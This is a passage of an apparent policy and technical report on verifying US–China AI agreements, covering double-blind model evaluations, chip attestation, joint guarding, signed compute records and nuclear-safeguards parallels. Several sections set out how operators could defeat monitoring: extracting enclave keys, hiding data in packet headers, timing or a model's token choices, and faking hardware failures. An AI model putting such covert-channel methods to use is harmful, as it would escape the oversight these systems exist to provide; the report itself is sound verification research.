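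The files in that pilot were public, so nobody had much reason to attack it. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot did not reach its main goal of protecting both organisations' confidential material. Google DeepMind announced a more demanding pilot on August 27, 2026, described in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026). It tested the company's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are secret, on a Google Cloud server with an Intel processor and an H100.

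The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model with questions from MLCommons, an industry group that produces AI benchmarks. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined, neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers.

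The testers still had to rely on Google in several ways. *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on the pilot, says that Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. Some of the model's code was proprietary, and the team judged it too difficult to replace in time, so the testers couldn't check all of it. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the exact builds of the enclave's operating system, because the build process uses private signing keys. AVERI knew about the proprietary code and accepted the arrangement.

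Google had an interest in seeing the questions, so the testers partly relied on the company they needed protection from. That may be acceptable when a company has signed a contract and wants a credible score. A Chinese tester worried about the US government would have had to distrust the cloud, the verification service and both chip vendors.

NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both the developer's and the data owner's assets. It plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

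### When the chips or the building change

Each guarantee depends on who made the chips and who runs the building. The table shows the four combinations when Americans test a Chinese model, and the entries also hold if the countries swap roles.

| Chips and site | Are the weights secret? | Are the questions secret? | Is the result true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips in Virginia | Huawei's report helps | Isolation protects them | Needs a repeat run |
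| American chips in Virginia | Not from the US government | American custody protects them | The testers can trust the chips |
| Chinese chips in Shanghai | They stay in Chinese hands | No | Needs outside evidence |
| American chips in Shanghai | China has to isolate the chips | The American vendor's report helps | The American vendor's report helps |

If the laboratory agreed to use NVIDIA accelerators in Virginia, the attestation report might still protect its weights from a dishonest technician, a criminal hacker or a cloud company acting alone, but it wouldn't protect them from the US government, which runs the building and can direct NVIDIA. A laboratory might accept that risk for a model it planned to publish, but probably not for its best secret model.

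The Americans would be much better off with American chips, because they could run the whole test on hardware they trusted. So they would have a reason to insist on them, just as the laboratory would have a reason to insist on Chinese chips. A test on Ascend chips followed by a short repeat run on American chips gives each side part of what it wants.

An American laboratory that had to send its model to Beijing could already buy some of what it would need. Alibaba Cloud's Confidential AI service runs models in enclaves on hardware such as Intel's TDX, and the company offers confidential instances in its Beijing region. China can't direct Intel, so an Intel attestation report would be useful to the American laboratory for the same reason that Huawei's report is useful in Virginia. The laboratory would also need a suitable root of trust for the accelerator. The service stores decryption keys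 in a component called Trustee, which the laboratory should run outside China because the Chinese host could otherwise release the keys itself.

Tests in the inspected state are harder for the testers. If the Americans brought their questions to Shanghai and ran them on Ascend accelerators, China would control both the vendor and the building. The laboratory's weights would stay under Chinese control, but Huawei's report couldn't guarantee that the questions stayed secret, so the testers should assume that China will read them.

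The testers could still get some value from the visit by using each question only once, though they would have to write new questions for every visit. The laboratory would commit to a hash of its weights before it saw the questions and would have to return the answers within hours, leaving little time to retrain the model. The testers would also need evidence that the answers came from the committed weights, since the laboratory could run a weaker model or have people edit the answers.

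American accelerators in Shanghai would protect the evaluation questions better, but the laboratory would worry that they might leak its weights. It would have to isolate the chips, as the Americans isolate the Ascend rack in Virginia. Designs that pair hardware from both states are meant to address both sides' concerns.

### Physical possession and joint guarding

An operator with physical possession of a machine, and enough skill and time, can defeat the enclaves in current chips. This weakens even the favourable case in Virginia, because the laboratory's preferred vendor can't stop American specialists from tampering with the rack once they have sole access to it.

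The specialists could steal the laboratory's model without touching the machine that runs it. If they extracted the signing key from one Ascend accelerator, they could forge its attestation report on another computer and receive the key that decrypts the weights. The laboratory should therefore remove an accelerator from its list if its own staff have lost sight of it, even for a few hours.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report by the research organisation RAND that defines five security levels for model weights. The top two are for models whose theft would be especially dangerous and are meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable states. At these levels, RAND strongly recommends enclaves, when available, and requires them to protect against physical attack. A dangerous Chinese model in an American government building would need that level of protection.

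Joint guarding can provide some of it. Chinese staff could accompany the rack from the factory to Virginia, seal its cabinet and stay beside it until both sides had watched it being destroyed. American staff could guard the same room to make sure nobody left with the questions. Each side would have its own cameras, and nobody from either side would be alone with the rack. Chinese staff could also put equipment between the rack and the building's power supply to smooth out its electricity use, which would make this side channel harder to exploit.

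Guards and attestation deal with different attacks, and an attacker would have to get past both. A guard can see someone opening the cabinet but can't tell whether an American technician at a keyboard has loaded altered software. Attestation can detect the altered software before the laboratory releases its key.

The benefit of guards grows with the number of tests, because the Americans only need to steal the weights once. Suppose an attack during each test had a 30 percent chance of success without guards, and guards stopped nine out of ten attacks that would have succeeded. The risk per test would fall to 3 percent. Over ten tests of the same model, the chance of losing the weights would fall from about 97 percent to 26 percent if the attempts were independent. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that the laboratory should agree to a few long tests instead of many short ones,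 even with good guards.

Joint guarding would be easier to accept at a test facility in a third country, because neither rival would own the building or have to admit the other's guards to one of its own government sites. The laboratory would still want Huawei's root, which would now also protect its weights from the facility's operator. The American testers would give up control of the building, so they would need their own guards and have to check for themselves that the rack was disconnected.

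The third country would gain access to two secrets that its intelligence agencies might want. Either rival could also pressure it or recruit someone at the facility. Trask and colleagues argue that users of their system needn't trust the cloud provider, so any of the parties or an outsider could host the enclave. Their argument is reasonable if the host can attack only through software. If the host can open the machine, the choice of host still matters, and a neutral country is safer only if both rivals keep guards there.

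Such a facility would be especially useful for the repeat run on American accelerators. If that run took place in Virginia, the United States would have influence over both the vendor and the building while the Chinese weights were on the chips. In a third country, with Chinese guards in the room, data collected by a hidden function in an American accelerator would still have to get past people whom Washington doesn't control.

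## Policing domestic companies and answering false accusations

An AI agreement would bind governments, but companies run many of the data centres, so a government that means to comply has to find out what its own companies are doing. Hygon's reports can help Beijing do this, even though American inspectors can't rely on them. China may also need to answer a false accusation. If the United States wanted an excuse to leave the agreement, it could fabricate a record of a forbidden training run, and China would want to show that no Chinese chip produced it. In both cases, the party with a motive to lie, whether a Chinese company or the United States, can't normally direct the Chinese vendor.

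### A government checking its own companies

Suppose the agreement limits the size of training runs, and a Chinese company secretly exceeds the limit to overtake a domestic competitor. China's regulator asks for attestation reports from the company's Hygon accelerators. The company would gain from a false report, but Hygon would have to deceive its own government to help one customer. A Hygon root therefore passes the test for this task, as an AMD root would if the US government were checking an American laboratory.

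Unlike foreign inspectors, the regulator can also order Hygon to hand over a list of every certificate it has issued, question the employees who guard the signing keys, and compare the chips in the building with Hygon's sales records. These powers would make it much harder for Hygon to hide an invented key from the Chinese regulator than from US inspectors.

The arrangement fails when the chip vendor is also the company being policed. If Huawei trains a model on its own accelerators, Huawei is vouching for itself. The US government would have the same problem with Google, which designs accelerators for its own data centres. A regulator could ask for a separate security module from another company, like the one already in use on some Hygon machines, or install its own sensors.

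### What nuclear inspectors do with a state's accounts

Nuclear safeguards already combine national record-keeping with international checks. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states without nuclear weapons don't divert civil nuclear material to make them. A committee drew up the standard safeguards agreement in 1970. According to an IAEA article, its basic idea was that safeguards would build on the work of a national organisation in each state. The resulting document, INFCIRC/153, requires every state to maintain its own system to account for and control nuclear material. *International Training Course on Implementation of State Systems of Accounting* (Hatcher, 1984) collects the lectures from an American course on building a system that meets both national and international requirements.

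INFCIRC/153 tells the agency to make full use of the state's system and avoid unnecessary duplication. But it treats the results of that system as findings for the agency to verify, and it says that verification must include independent measurements and observations. Nuclear Engineering International describes the routine: inspectors count items such as fuel assemblies, measure their properties, and compare the results with the declared figures and the operator's records. For each accounting area, the agency then states how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is. The sum is

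unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A similar account could cover computing. A Chinese data centre with 10,000 accelerators has 7.2 million accelerator-hours available in a 30-day month. If the company's signed records show 6.5 million hours of permitted work and 600,000 idle hours, that leaves 100,000 hours, or 1.4 percent, unaccounted for. The Chinese regulator would ask the company to explain the gap, then pass the account to the American inspectors.

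The inspectors should treat the account as a declaration, even if Hygon has signed every line. They would re-run a sample of the jobs and compare the idle hours with their own power readings. If the readings supported only 300,000 idle hours, the gap would grow to 400,000 hours, or 5.6 percent. Computing is harder to audit than uranium in one respect. Inspectors can usually weigh uranium later, but they can only measure idle hours with meters running at the time.

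### When the government is part of the scheme

INFCIRC/153 also requires the agency to take account of how technically effective the state's system is. An AI agreement could copy this only in part, because a national system that is very effective against companies may be useless against the government that runs it.

Suppose American inspectors see a 5 percent chance that a Chinese company is cheating alone and a 15 percent chance that it is cheating with its government's help. Using the earlier illustrative figures, a company acting alone gets a valid Hygon report 9.75 percent of the time, a company with state help gets one 90.5 percent of the time, and a compliant company gets one 99 percent of the time. A valid report then changes the inspectors' estimates as follows:

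| | Before the report | After a valid report |
|---|---|---|
| The company is cheating alone | 5% | 0.5% |
| The company and the state are cheating together | 15% | 14.6% |
| There is no violation | 80% | 84.9% |

The inspectors could reasonably spend less time looking for rogue companies, but they would have almost no reason to relax their search for a state programme.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the older nuclear safeguards system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections because inspectors relied too heavily on what it declared. Governments then greatly strengthened the system. Under the later agreements, called Additional Protocols, the International Atomic Energy Agency investigates suspect sites much more often. It also receives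 tips from national intelligence agencies.

Cheating might involve only part of a government. A Chinese military laboratory might get Hygon's help without telling the ministry responsible for the treaty, and an American intelligence agency might do the same with AMD. The ministry could then pass on false reports in good faith.

If inspectors discover a violation, the government may blame the company. Valid Hygon reports would make that excuse harder to believe, because the company would have had to defeat the chip's protections itself or get help from someone with access to the vendor's keys. Beijing could support its account by showing how the company did it and prosecuting those responsible.

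### Answering a fabricated record

Suppose the United States publishes a log that appears to show 2,000 Hygon accelerators in Guizhou running a forbidden training job on March 3. Anyone could fabricate an unsigned log, but if the agreement requires each job record to carry a signature from the chip that ran it, China can ask to see the signatures. The United States can't forge them without the chips' private keys, and it can't direct Hygon to help. China would have much less protection if the accelerators came from NVIDIA, because the United States might get the company to sign the false record. For the same reason, an American data centre accused by China would be better protected if it used American chips.

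If records are authenticated with a shared secret key, anyone who can check a record can also forge one, so the inspectors could fabricate evidence. Public-key signatures avoid this because the key used to check a record can't be used to sign one. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), a Sandia paper, recommends public-key authentication for monitoring systems that many states share.

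Even with signatures, an accuser can use other evidence, such as a satellite image or an anonymous witness. Under the nuclear test-ban treaty (text published by CTBTO), a state can base an inspection request on data from the treaty's monitoring network, its own technical intelligence, or both. To answer an accusation based on outside evidence, China would have to show what its chips were really doing, and a clean record signed by Hygon would persuade few people. The test-ban treaty handles accusations partly through procedure. The accused state has up to 72 hours to explain itself, and a state that abuses the right to request inspections can temporarily lose that right.

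### Records that incriminate the signer

A record signed by Hygon would be far more persuasive if it showed a forbidden run than if it showed a permitted one. Beijing might order Hygon to fake evidence of compliance, but it has little reason to fake evidence of its own violation. Courts in many countries similarly give weight to a statement that harms the person who made it.

Suppose inspectors begin with a 20 percent estimate that China is violating the agreement. Suppose also that an incriminating signed record reaches them from one violator in ten, perhaps through a careless operator or a whistleblower, and from one compliant state in a thousand, for example because someone mislabelled a job. When such a record appears, the estimated chance of a violation rises to about 96 percent. In the earlier calculation, a valid report that cleared China lowered the estimate only from 20 to 18.6 percent.

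The result depends heavily on the keys staying secret. If there were also a 2 percent chance that a rival had stolen a key and used it to frame a compliant China, the same record would raise the estimate to only about 54 percent. American officials who were sure that nobody on their side had forged the record could be more confident than that, but officials in Brazil or India, who might have to vote on sanctions, would have no way to be equally sure.

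### The keys of the nuclear test ban

States that distrust each other already exchange signed monitoring data. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network is running, although the treaty is not yet in force. According to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty, 293 of 321 planned stations had passed certification by the end of 2025. The stations are designed to detect explosions in the ground, sea and air, and to sample the air for radioactive material. Host states generally own and operate them, so a country that conducts a forbidden test could be operating the equipment that records it.

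Each station signs its data with a private key. A security token at the station generates the key pair, and the public key goes to a certificate authority through a secure portal (Sandia National Laboratories, *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)*, 2014). Tamper-resistant hardware holds the private key, and the CTBTO itself runs the key infrastructure (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, *CTBTO*, 2012). People still do part of the work, and in April 2026 the CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* taught nominated station staff to generate keys, request certificates and install them.

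Stations that transmit continuously send their data in short frames. In the newer of the two formats that Coyne and colleagues describe, the station signs each sensor's data and then the whole frame, which carries a sequence number. The data centre in Vienna and the national data centres fetch the station's certificate and check the signatures separately. If data fails the check, the Vienna centre does not use it to detect explosions. Because the treaty gives every member the raw data, Chinese and American analysts can check data from each other's stations.

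The certificate authority could still cheat by certifying a false key for a station. Crawford and Chadwick, in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system operated by mutually distrusting parties*, describe one way to prevent this. They don't name the organisation they studied, but its network closely resembles the test ban's. Its members worried that one country might use traces of an industrial accident to accuse another of hostile military activity. The organisation's procedure for a new station key had four steps:

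1. A team at the station generates the key pair.
2. Observers there send the public key to the key centre under their own signatures.
3. Several authorised operators at the centre check those signatures, and a minimum number of them must approve the request.
4. The certificate authority issues the certificate.

If a key needed approval from three of five operators, for example, two corrupt operators couldn't certify an invented one. The precautions took a lot of work, and some users thought they weren't worth it.

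An AI agreement could use this arrangement for its job records. An international body would certify which key belongs to which data centre, so neither Hygon nor AMD could add a key on its own. The arrangement would do less to show that the records are true. *Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) separates authenticating data from authenticating equipment. Station signatures do only the first, so a station will sign false vibrations if its host feeds them to the seismometer.

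The test ban can tolerate this weakness because an explosion may shake instruments in many countries, and a host that falsifies its data must explain why its neighbours' records differ. Crawford and Chadwick likewise concluded that trust in their network depended on its many stations, methods and participants, all of which were in place before the treaty was signed. AI training lacks this outside check, since a training run in Guizhou produces no signal that a station in Kazakhstan could record.

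### Stolen keys and disowned records

Someone who steals a station's key can forge its data, and someone who steals Hygon's certificate-signing key can certify chips that don't exist. Equipment can make keys harder to steal on site. In a sensor design presented by Sandia National Laboratories (2019), the enclosure destroys the private key when it detects tampering. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999) showed that a data centre could order a station to replace its key pair and then retrieve the new public key. Neither measure helps if Hygon keeps copies of its chips' keys and a foreign agency steals them. Those copies could help China hide a violation, but they could also help a rival frame it, so Beijing has a reason to want Hygon to delete them.

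Committing to records in advance stops a state from changing its account and limits the damage if a signing key is later stolen. Every midnight, the Guizhou data centre would send Washington and several other governments one hash covering that day's signed records. Anyone who later accused China over March 3 would have to show that the record they cited belonged to the March 3 hash, so someone who stole a key in June couldn't add a record to March.

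This protection might also help a guilty operator, who could leave the incriminating record out of the daily hash. If a whistleblower then smuggled the record out, it would look just like a forgery made with a stolen key. Ignoring all signed records outside the hash would protect China from forgers, but it would also mean ignoring the whistleblower's real evidence. A more sensible rule would treat such records as grounds for a visit, but not as proof of a violation.

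China could also try to disown a genuine record by publishing the chip's private key and arguing that anybody could have written the incriminating file. This would achieve little if other governments already held a daily hash that included the record. For records outside the hash, the date of the leak matters. The test-ban network keeps revocation lists that document when certificates were valid, and an AI agreement could make each state responsible for anything its keys signed until it reported them lost.

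A violator could get around that rule by reporting a false theft just before it broke the agreement. Inspectors should therefore stop accepting records from a chip as soon as its owner reports the key lost, and require a new key and an inspection before accepting more. The rule would also be hard on an honest state that discovered a theft months late. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) proposed a scheme with several authentication channels, in which no party acting alone could weaken the others' confidence in the data.

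### Records that never arrive

A state can avoid signing incriminating evidence by producing no record. On August 8, 2019, there was an explosion at a Russian military test site near Severodvinsk. Dubna and Kirov, the two nearest Russian stations that sample the air for radioactive material, stopped transmitting on August 10, according to Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast*. Russian officials told the test-ban organisation that they had "communication and network issues". The Moscow Times (2019) reported that the stations stopped transmitting just before particles from the blast were likely to reach them.

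The German broadcaster DW quoted Anne Pellegrino of the James Martin Center, an American research institute, who suspected that Russia wanted to keep information about the accident secret. The timing supports that suspicion. The network's standards allow such a station at most 15 days of downtime a year. If two stations each used the full allowance at independent times, the chance of both being down on a given day would be only about 0.17 percent. But the faults might not be independent. Coyne and colleagues note that a country may route data from several stations through one central point on its way to Vienna, so a single failure there could cut off data from all of them.

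Even if Russia had cut off the data deliberately, that wouldn't have shown that it had broken the test ban. *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019), a guest post on Arms Control Wonk, points out that the explosion was not a clandestine nuclear test. A state may cut off data to hide an embarrassing accident or a military secret that the treaty doesn't cover.

Sequence numbers reveal some missing records. If a data centre's records jump from 4,100 to 4,131, inspectors know that 30 are missing and can ask for them. But they would see no gap if the operator never created a record for a secret job, and would then need evidence from outside the chip.

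Under nuclear safeguards, the IAEA can act on missing information without first proving a violation. INFCIRC/153 allows its board to report a state when the agency is "not able to verify" that the state has diverted no nuclear material. An AI agreement could similarly give a data centre a short period to restore missing records, then require a visit. If the state refused the visit, the inspectors would report that they could no longer confirm its compliance.

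## Combining hardware from both states

If only a Hygon device signs the job records from a data centre in Guizhou, China can forge evidence that it complied, and if only an American device signs them, the United States can forge evidence that China didn't. Requiring both signatures prevents much of this forgery, because each state can rely on the device it supplied.

### Two signatures on one record

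Simmons worked out this idea for nuclear monitoring in 1988. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* describes the end of nearly two decades of work at Sandia on a system that two deceitful parties could both believe. The solution joins two or more private authentication channels, one from each party, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. With digital signatures, a version for two states could work like this:

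1. An instrument in the data centre produces a record, m.
2. An American device signs it: s_US = Sign_US(m).
3. A Chinese device signs the record and the American signature together: s_CN = Sign_CN(m ‖ s_US).
4. The record goes to both governments unencrypted, so China can read everything that leaves the building.
5. Anyone with the two public keys can check the signatures, and nobody accepts a record unless both are valid.

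China can make its own device sign a false record, but it can't produce the American device's signature. Likewise, the United States can't invent a violation without the Chinese device's signature. Officials in Brazil, who belong to neither side, can believe the record as long as they don't think the two governments forged it together. If they suspect that, they can add a third device with its own signature. In the general scheme, as Simmons puts it, an undetectable forgery requires all the parties to collude.

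Brazil's device would also help if China tried to disown a record by publishing its private key. The United States would still know that it hadn't forged the record, but Brazil would have some reason to doubt it, because the United States could now produce both its own signature and China's. A signature from Brazil's device would reduce that doubt, because the United States couldn't produce it.

Simmons assumes that the system collecting the data works properly, and considers only later tampering, such as altering a record or resending an old one. That is a large assumption when a Hygon accelerator collects the data, because both devices would sign any false record it passed on. Two signatures are therefore much more useful when both devices can observe the data centre's activity themselves.

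### What a second root adds and what it costs

Suppose China can get a false record out of a Chinese device with a probability of 0.9 and out of an American device with a probability of 0.05. These figures are illustrative, like the earlier ones for a single root. If both devices must agree and their failures are independent, China succeeds with a probability of

0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045

Secrecy follows a different rule, because one leak is enough. Suppose both devices hold a Chinese model, and the chance that its weights reach the United States is 0.02 through the Chinese device and 0.6 through the American one. The chance of a leak through at least one of them is

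1 − (1 − 0.02)(1 − 0.6) = 0.608

| What goes wrong | Chinese device alone | American device alone | Both devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| China passes off a false record of compliance | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| The United States passes off a false record of a violation | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| Chinese weights leak, if the devices hold them | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.608 |

For a data centre in Virginia, the Chinese and American columns change places.

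Adding the Chinese device reduces the American inspectors' risk only from 5 percent to 4.5 percent, but it reduces China's risk of a fabricated accusation from 90 percent to 4.5 percent. So the main reason to include the inspected state's vendor is to make the inspectors' device acceptable to that state.

The assumption of independence matters more when a company cheats without Beijing's help than when China itself cheats. China would have to defeat the American device, so its chance of success would be at most 0.05 even if one flaw could defeat both devices. Such a company might have a 0.05 chance against each device. Its chance against both would be 0.0025 if the devices' flaws were unrelated, and as high as 0.05 if they ran the same faulty code.

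Requiring the two devices to agree also gives each state a veto. If an accurate record showed a forbidden training run, China could make its own device disagree, and no valid record would exist. Inspectors therefore have to investigate disagreements, although many will come from accidental faults. If each device had such a fault in 1 percent of reporting periods, at least one would have a fault in about 2 percent of periods. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for MIRI, Cankaya worries that a cheat could pass off a mismatch as a malfunction, and that inspectors who treated every malfunction as cheating would soon destroy the treaty. The two states would need to measure the ordinary fault rate beforehand and agree on how to investigate disagreements.

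If the American device receives only hashes, it has no weights to leak. But it can then show only that nobody changed the hashes after it received them. To check whether the hashes match what the data centre sent, it needs access to the traffic itself.

### Devices that hash the same traffic

Both states could observe the traffic on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Harack and colleagues ask whether two or more independently designed systems could make the same cryptographic commitments to that traffic, in the form of hashes, even if both states didn't trust any one system. Only the inspected state's system would keep a copy of the traffic. Inspectors could later choose some of the hashes, and the inspected state would have to produce the matching data for a confidential check.

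Harack and colleagues leave this as a question for future work. They add that a third system, from a credible third party, could help by alerting everyone when the commitments don't match. It could also show which device didn't match the others, but accepting a result by majority vote would be a mistake. Suppose China could corrupt the third device with a probability of 0.2. If any two matching hashes were enough, China would succeed about 22 percent of the time, because its own device would need only one other to match it. If all three had to match, China would succeed 0.9 percent of the time.

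Cankaya and colleagues have worked out a pair of this kind in much more detail. Besides hashing the traffic, their gateway has to stop the operator from hiding the results of a secret computation in ordinary traffic. In a Chinese data centre, an outgoing packet would pass through it as follows:

1. Before the packet arrives, an American and a Chinese device each choose a random number and exchange hashes of their choices. They then reveal the numbers and combine them, r = r_US ⊕ r_CN, where ⊕ compares the two numbers bit by bit. Neither side can steer the result, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's.
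2. A device called an active warden overwrites the parts of the packet's header that the sender could choose freely, using the shared random numbers where the header has to be unpredictable. The choice of a port number could otherwise carry about 15 bits of hidden information per connection.
3. The warden holds packets for a short time, such as 10 milliseconds, and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them carry no message.
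4. An American processor hashes the contents of a group of packets.
5. A Chinese device forwards the hashes to the inspectors at regular intervals.
6. China calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and compares them with what the American processor sent. The American processor checks that the Chinese device forwarded its hashes unchanged.

Neither side has to trust the warden, since both know which random numbers it should use and both can see its output. They do have to trust the optical splitters that let them see it. Cankaya explains in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that the simplest kind is two strands of glass fused together. It has no transistors or software in which to hide anything. Inspectors from both countries could examine it under a microscope, or replace it and take the original to a laboratory, which makes it far easier to check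 than a processor.

Even genuine hashes can reveal secrets if each covers too little text. If a packet contained a single token (a word or part of a word), the United States could hash every token in the model's vocabulary of about 200,000 and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could recover any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing many packets together.

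Storing the evidence seems affordable. For 100,000 accelerators working at full capacity, the inspectors would have to store at most 200 petabytes of hashes a year, and the data centre about 1,260 petabytes of traffic. Hard drives for the traffic would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre.

Nobody has yet shown that the whole gateway works in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues tested it only in a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. They estimate that the 100,000 accelerators would send out about 320 gigabits a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Other researchers have built wardens that run at 100 gigabits a second, and faster hashing hardware exists, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. It will be harder to show that skilled attackers can't get information past the complete device.

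The best hiding place may be the model's own answers. A language model usually has several reasonable ways to continue a sentence, and an operator could use the choice between them to send a message. Inspectors can re-run the model to see whether it would have chosen the same tokens, but small rounding differences leave some doubt. Cankaya and colleagues put the remaining capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. A data centre with 200,000 accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then smuggle out

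200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model would leak in less than three days in the worst case, where the operator controls every answer. Faked hardware failures would leak only about 1,000 bits a day. The remedy is to record enough about each computation, such as how many requests the accelerator processed together, for inspectors to reproduce it exactly.

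*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* also treats this as the quantity to control. In its design, a device on the inspectors' side records commitments to encrypted traffic, and the data centre must show that a permitted computation predicts randomly chosen outputs well. If the permitted computation gives a token probability p, the token carries −log2(p) bits that the computation doesn't explain. That is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.0014 bits when p is 0.999.

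A gateway of this kind limits only what leaves the data centre. An operator could still send instructions in, and a secret computation whose result fits into a few bits could still be worth running. The operator might also bypass the gateway by using radio signals or the power lines. Both states would therefore still have to guard the building, and inspectors would need evidence about how much computing took place.

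### When both sides' computers need the secret data

Someone eventually has to check the data behind the hashes. For this, Cankaya proposes a small facility inside the inspected state's data centre, with at least three separate computer clusters: one that the inspected state trusts, one that the inspectors trust and one from a third party. Every cluster receives the same data and runs the same checks. A result leaves the facility only if all the clusters agree, and both states see exactly what leaves.

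All three clusters handle the plaintext, which may include the model's weights. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits to the inspectors could matter, and relies on isolation and close guarding to prevent it. Isolating and guarding the facility is more practical than protecting a whole data centre to the same standard, because the facility might fill only three racks. If isolation stopped nine out of ten leaks through the American cluster, its figure would fall from 0.6 to 0.06, and the combined figure for the American and Chinese clusters would fall to about 0.08.

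Requiring the clusters' answers to match also creates a small leak. The American cluster could deliberately give a wrong answer only when some fact about the Chinese data was true. Everyone would notice whether the answers matched, so the United States would learn one bit. The two states would therefore have to set a limit on faults and stop to investigate if it was exceeded.

Inspectors could even use Huawei's accelerators to check work done on Huawei's accelerators. Cankaya suggests having a small, simple American device, the instructor, control an untrusted accelerator. The instructor passes on the inputs of a declared job but withholds China's claimed output. An accelerator with a hidden function for faking a match would have to do the computation because it wouldn't have the claimed output to copy. The method would be weaker if China could hide that output in the inputs, for example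 in a random seed. The two sides could choose seeds with a joint coin flip, but China would still supply the other inputs.

A second root can also help secrecy if reading the data requires both states' keys. Harack and colleagues describe a system that encrypts a newly trained model with one key from each state and keeps it locked until the checks are finished. If the keys failed independently, with the same illustrative chances of 0.02 and 0.6, the chance of a leak would be 1.2 percent. This protects the model in storage and on its way to a checking facility, but not during testing, when a computer has to decrypt it. China would also need the American key before it could use its own model. Harack and colleagues think this would encourage cooperation when the checks find a discrepancy, but China might reasonably fear that the United States would withhold the key for other reasons.

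### Choosing at random from jointly built equipment

Nuclear researchers have a different way to share control of one device. Both sides usually want to be the last to examine an instrument in private before it measures a warhead, and only one of them can be. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, suggest a way round this:

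1. The two sides design the instrument together and build several identical copies.
2. The inspected state examines every copy in private, until it is satisfied that none will reveal its secrets.
3. The inspectors choose one copy at random for the inspection.
4. They choose one or more others to take home and examine as thoroughly as they like. The remaining copies go into storage under both sides' seals.
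5. Both sides test the chosen instrument together, then use it.

The inspected state has approved whichever copy the inspectors use. It could have tampered with some copies during its private examination, but it doesn't know which ones will end up in the inspectors' laboratory. Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspectors use one and take three home. If the inspected state has altered two, the chance that the inspectors use an altered copy and take home only good ones is

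2/10 × (8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7) = 0.133

The chance that at least one altered copy goes to the laboratory is 53 percent. In this example, the cheater does best by altering two copies, because altering more makes discovery more likely and altering only one makes the inspectors less likely to use an altered copy.

In *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (2001), Kouzes and Fuller call random selection perhaps the most powerful tool for authentication. They rate ordinary testing much lower, because a test can find a broken instrument but can't reveal a hidden function that waits for a secret trigger. They also advise designers to consider an older, simpler processor over a fast modern one with unnecessary features.

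Even with random selection, both sides have to guard the chosen copy until the inspection, and the inspectors have to guard the copies they take home. MacArthur and colleagues warn that the procedure could become cumbersome and expensive, and that its practical details are poorly understood. Joint testing may also be very limited, because it is hard to put a known sample into the instrument without the inspected state realising which sample it is.

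For AI, the method would suit a network tap or a simple signing device better than an accelerator, because the inspectors' laboratory has to recognise an altered copy, and no laboratory can do that reliably for the most advanced chips. Random selection also does not help if Huawei has put the same hidden function in every copy or kept the copies' keys.

### A Russian instrument for Russian plutonium

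The closest historical case of a measuring system built by the inspected side is the AVNG, an instrument for checking plutonium whose properties were secret. Smith writes in *AVNG*, an annotated bibliography from Los Alamos, that the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency all took part in the initial design. The United States paid for the final system, and VNIIEF, the Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov, built it.

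The AVNG took detailed measurements behind an information barrier, a combination of equipment and procedures that kept the raw data from the inspectors. In secure mode, it showed only a red or green light for each agreed property. In open mode, which was only for plutonium that wasn't secret, it displayed everything its detectors had collected. *AVNG System Demonstration* reports that VNIIEF showed the system to American and Russian observers in June 2009, using both modes and several sources containing kilograms of plutonium.

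In open mode, American observers could compare the instrument's results with material they knew about, so they could have more confidence in the lights when the material was secret. But a dishonest builder could make an instrument that worked correctly in open mode and cheated in secure mode, since the instrument has to detect which mode it is in. If inspectors could put known, non-secret plutonium through secure mode in a random order that the Russian side couldn't predict, it would be harder to make the instrument cheat only on the secret material.

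Checking a Huawei rack with a public model has the same weakness, so the testers should sometimes run the public model under the secret conditions, with only the score visible. The AVNG shows only that rivals can reach the demonstration stage. MacArthur and colleagues say that it explored some of the issues of joint development but was not truly joint. An accelerator is also far more complicated than a plutonium detector.

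### Changing the keys on an existing chip

Letting inspectors take over the approval of a chip's system software, as Baker and colleagues propose, would be quicker than building new equipment. Many chips store the approval key, or a hash of it, in fuses that can't be reset. If a Hygon chip had a spare key slot, inspectors could write their own key into it and permanently cancel Hygon's.

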